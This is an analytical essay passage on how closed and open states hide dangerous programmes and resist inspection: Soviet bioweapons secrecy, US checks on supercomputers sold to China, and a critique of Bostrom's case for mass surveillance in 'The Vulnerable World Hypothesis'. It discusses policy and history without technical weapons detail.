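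The authorities blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls. They killed more than 100 stray dogs and other animals to support the story, and refused requests from independent scientists to investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Foreign governments learned much of what they knew from defectors such as Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat who left in 1992. According to *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview, the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the programme in 1993. By 1999 Western experts had been unable to visit the Defence Ministry's sites and did not know what had happened to the seed culture stocks or to thousands of the staff.

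The Soviet police state could closely control the programme's scientists, which helped keep the work secret. An employee who told a journalist or a foreign colleague about it would have risked prison, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed the story.

Open societies also run secret programmes. The United States had run one since the Second World War. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the government had secretly been building and testing parts of germ weapons for what it called defensive research. Once the story was published, arms-control experts could argue about whether the work broke the treaty.

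### Checking American computers in China

Foreign inspection is another way to learn what a closed state does. In November 1997 Congress required the Commerce Department to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies sold to countries such as China. China had refused such checks since the early 1980s, saying they violated its sovereignty. It agreed to them in June 1998, on these conditions:

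- China would treat each American request as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American diplomats could attend only if invited.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
- No check could happen more than six months after the computer had arrived.

A buyer that wanted to hide its work could run harmless programs for six months and then run whatever it liked. By 12 November 1998, the United States and China had completed one check, and another was pending. The Clinton administration told Congress that China would object if the full terms became public, so it kept them secret.

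A case from the year before shows the difficulties the Americans faced. A Hong Kong dealer had sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese research institute, but the "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" replaced it as the buyer before delivery. When American officials asked about the sale, a Chinese ministry first denied any military connection. It then said that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the Changsha institute did not exist. The ministry declined to help recover the computer, but the machine went back to the United States in November 1997.

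Better terms would not have solved every problem. GAO found that these checks usually confirmed only that a computer was where it should be and revealed little about how it was used. The U.S. government also used its existing powers poorly. Commerce officials admitted that they no longer reviewed computer logs and had never made a short-notice visit.

A closed state can accept closer inspection when it wants a computer badly enough. China let an American engineer read the logs of its weather agency's IBM machine. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) reports that a 1991 joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences proposed that US officials monitor detailed logs of American computers in Russia. Such inspection covers only the imported machine, not any the state has built itself.

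Open societies resist inspection too. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known philosophical argument for watching everyone. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

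The argument has seven steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. One such technology might let a single person or small group cause mass destruction with ordinary materials.
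3. Somebody would use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people today.
4. Other remedies are unreliable. Secrets leak or get rediscovered, the materials may be everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction.
5. States would therefore need to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack.
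6. Every state would have to do this, because one unwatched country could be enough. That requires strong global governance.
7. The system would have to exist beforehand, since it would take years to build and the warning might last only hours or days.

Bostrom illustrates the fifth step with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Encryption would not prevent this monitoring, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

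He calls the first step an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument gives a reason for more surveillance, roughly in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

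Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes the fourth step, arguing that faster progress also produces antidotes, such as cheap vaccines and better masks, which could deal with an engineered virus without surveillance. A commenter on the essay replied that inventing an antidote is not enough, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defence may have to be in place everywhere. This seems right for a fast-spreading virus, but it supports stockpiling defences early as much as it supports surveillance.

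Suppose the panopticon watched eight billion people, of whom 8,000 were planning an attack. If it caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would find 7,200 plotters and flag about 80 million innocent people, or roughly 11,000 for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To reach that ratio while still catching 90% of plotters, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

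Bostrom says that a flag would normally lead to a question rather than an arrest. That works if the officer can recognise danger when they see it. Bostrom accepts that surveillance depends on telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, which is the hardest part in protein design.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This weakens the case for building a partial version of the panopticon, but it doesn't show that the full version would fail, because existing systems are far less thorough.

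**Abuse of power.** Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. Cremer and Kemp argue that frightened governments tend to take emergency powers and keep them, and that nothing justifies such powers as easily as the threat of extinction. To limit abuse, Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies could share control, so that none could use the system alone, or that a government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

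The first reply is the most useful, but nobody has made shared control work at anything near this scale. The second is weak, as Bostrom partly admits, because a later government could switch the system on.

Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that oppression could create the people the system is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. The idea is plausible, but fiction is weak evidence for it. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that the effect would be modest. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number needed to cause a catastrophe is uncertain by several powers of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of six tenfold ranges, halving the number of attackers covers 0.3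 of one range, or 5% of all six. By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of attackers would raise the risk by about the same amount.

The most damaging objection is that surveillance leaves state programmes unwatched, and the Soviet case supports it. Cremer and Kemp point out that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are often the organisations that control the surveillance: armed forces, powerful states and very large technology companies. Tabarrok goes further and argues that a world surveillance state would seek out dangerous technologies to keep itself in power.

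Bostrom agrees that domestic surveillance may do nothing about dangers from states and could make them worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that controlled their people well. He wants a system that suppresses activities opposed by nearly everyone, including a country's most powerful groups, but those groups support secret weapons programmes. His remedy is global governance with inspections as intrusive as necessary, though he admits that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let a better one replace it. The 1998 agreement with China suggests that states are far from accepting even the inspections.

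He also proposes smaller steps to take first, including background checks in some laboratories, stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Someone who rejects the panopticon can support all of these.

### Where the contrast blurs

The United States has kept its most dangerous science secret despite its openness about government. Cremer and Kemp describe how the threat of nuclear war led to unprecedented secrecy in the American military and intelligence agencies. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and argue that it weakened democratic control over the people who built them.

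Nationality rules are common in open societies too. The American government tried to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off university computers in 1985, and in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two AI models. It has enforced such rules unevenly. In the late 1990s foreign visitors to the US nuclear weapons laboratories used computers so fast that they required an export licence, and Commerce officials could not recall the laboratories ever applying for one. According to Johnston, American manufacturers complained in the 1980s that Japan had agreed to similar controls but enforced them less strictly.

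Private companies also do much of the surveillance in open societies. An American AI company can close a scientist's account without a judge's approval. The practical difference from a closed society is that the scientist can complain to a newspaper, look for another provider and campaign for a law to protect her.

China leaves some research fairly free. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt universities and companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. A laboratory in Guangzhou could train a protein model for its own use without the security assessment that a public chatbot may need. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts models made only for research. A German laboratory would face no more scrutiny under that law than the Guangzhou laboratory does under the Chinese rules, but German journalists could report on its work.
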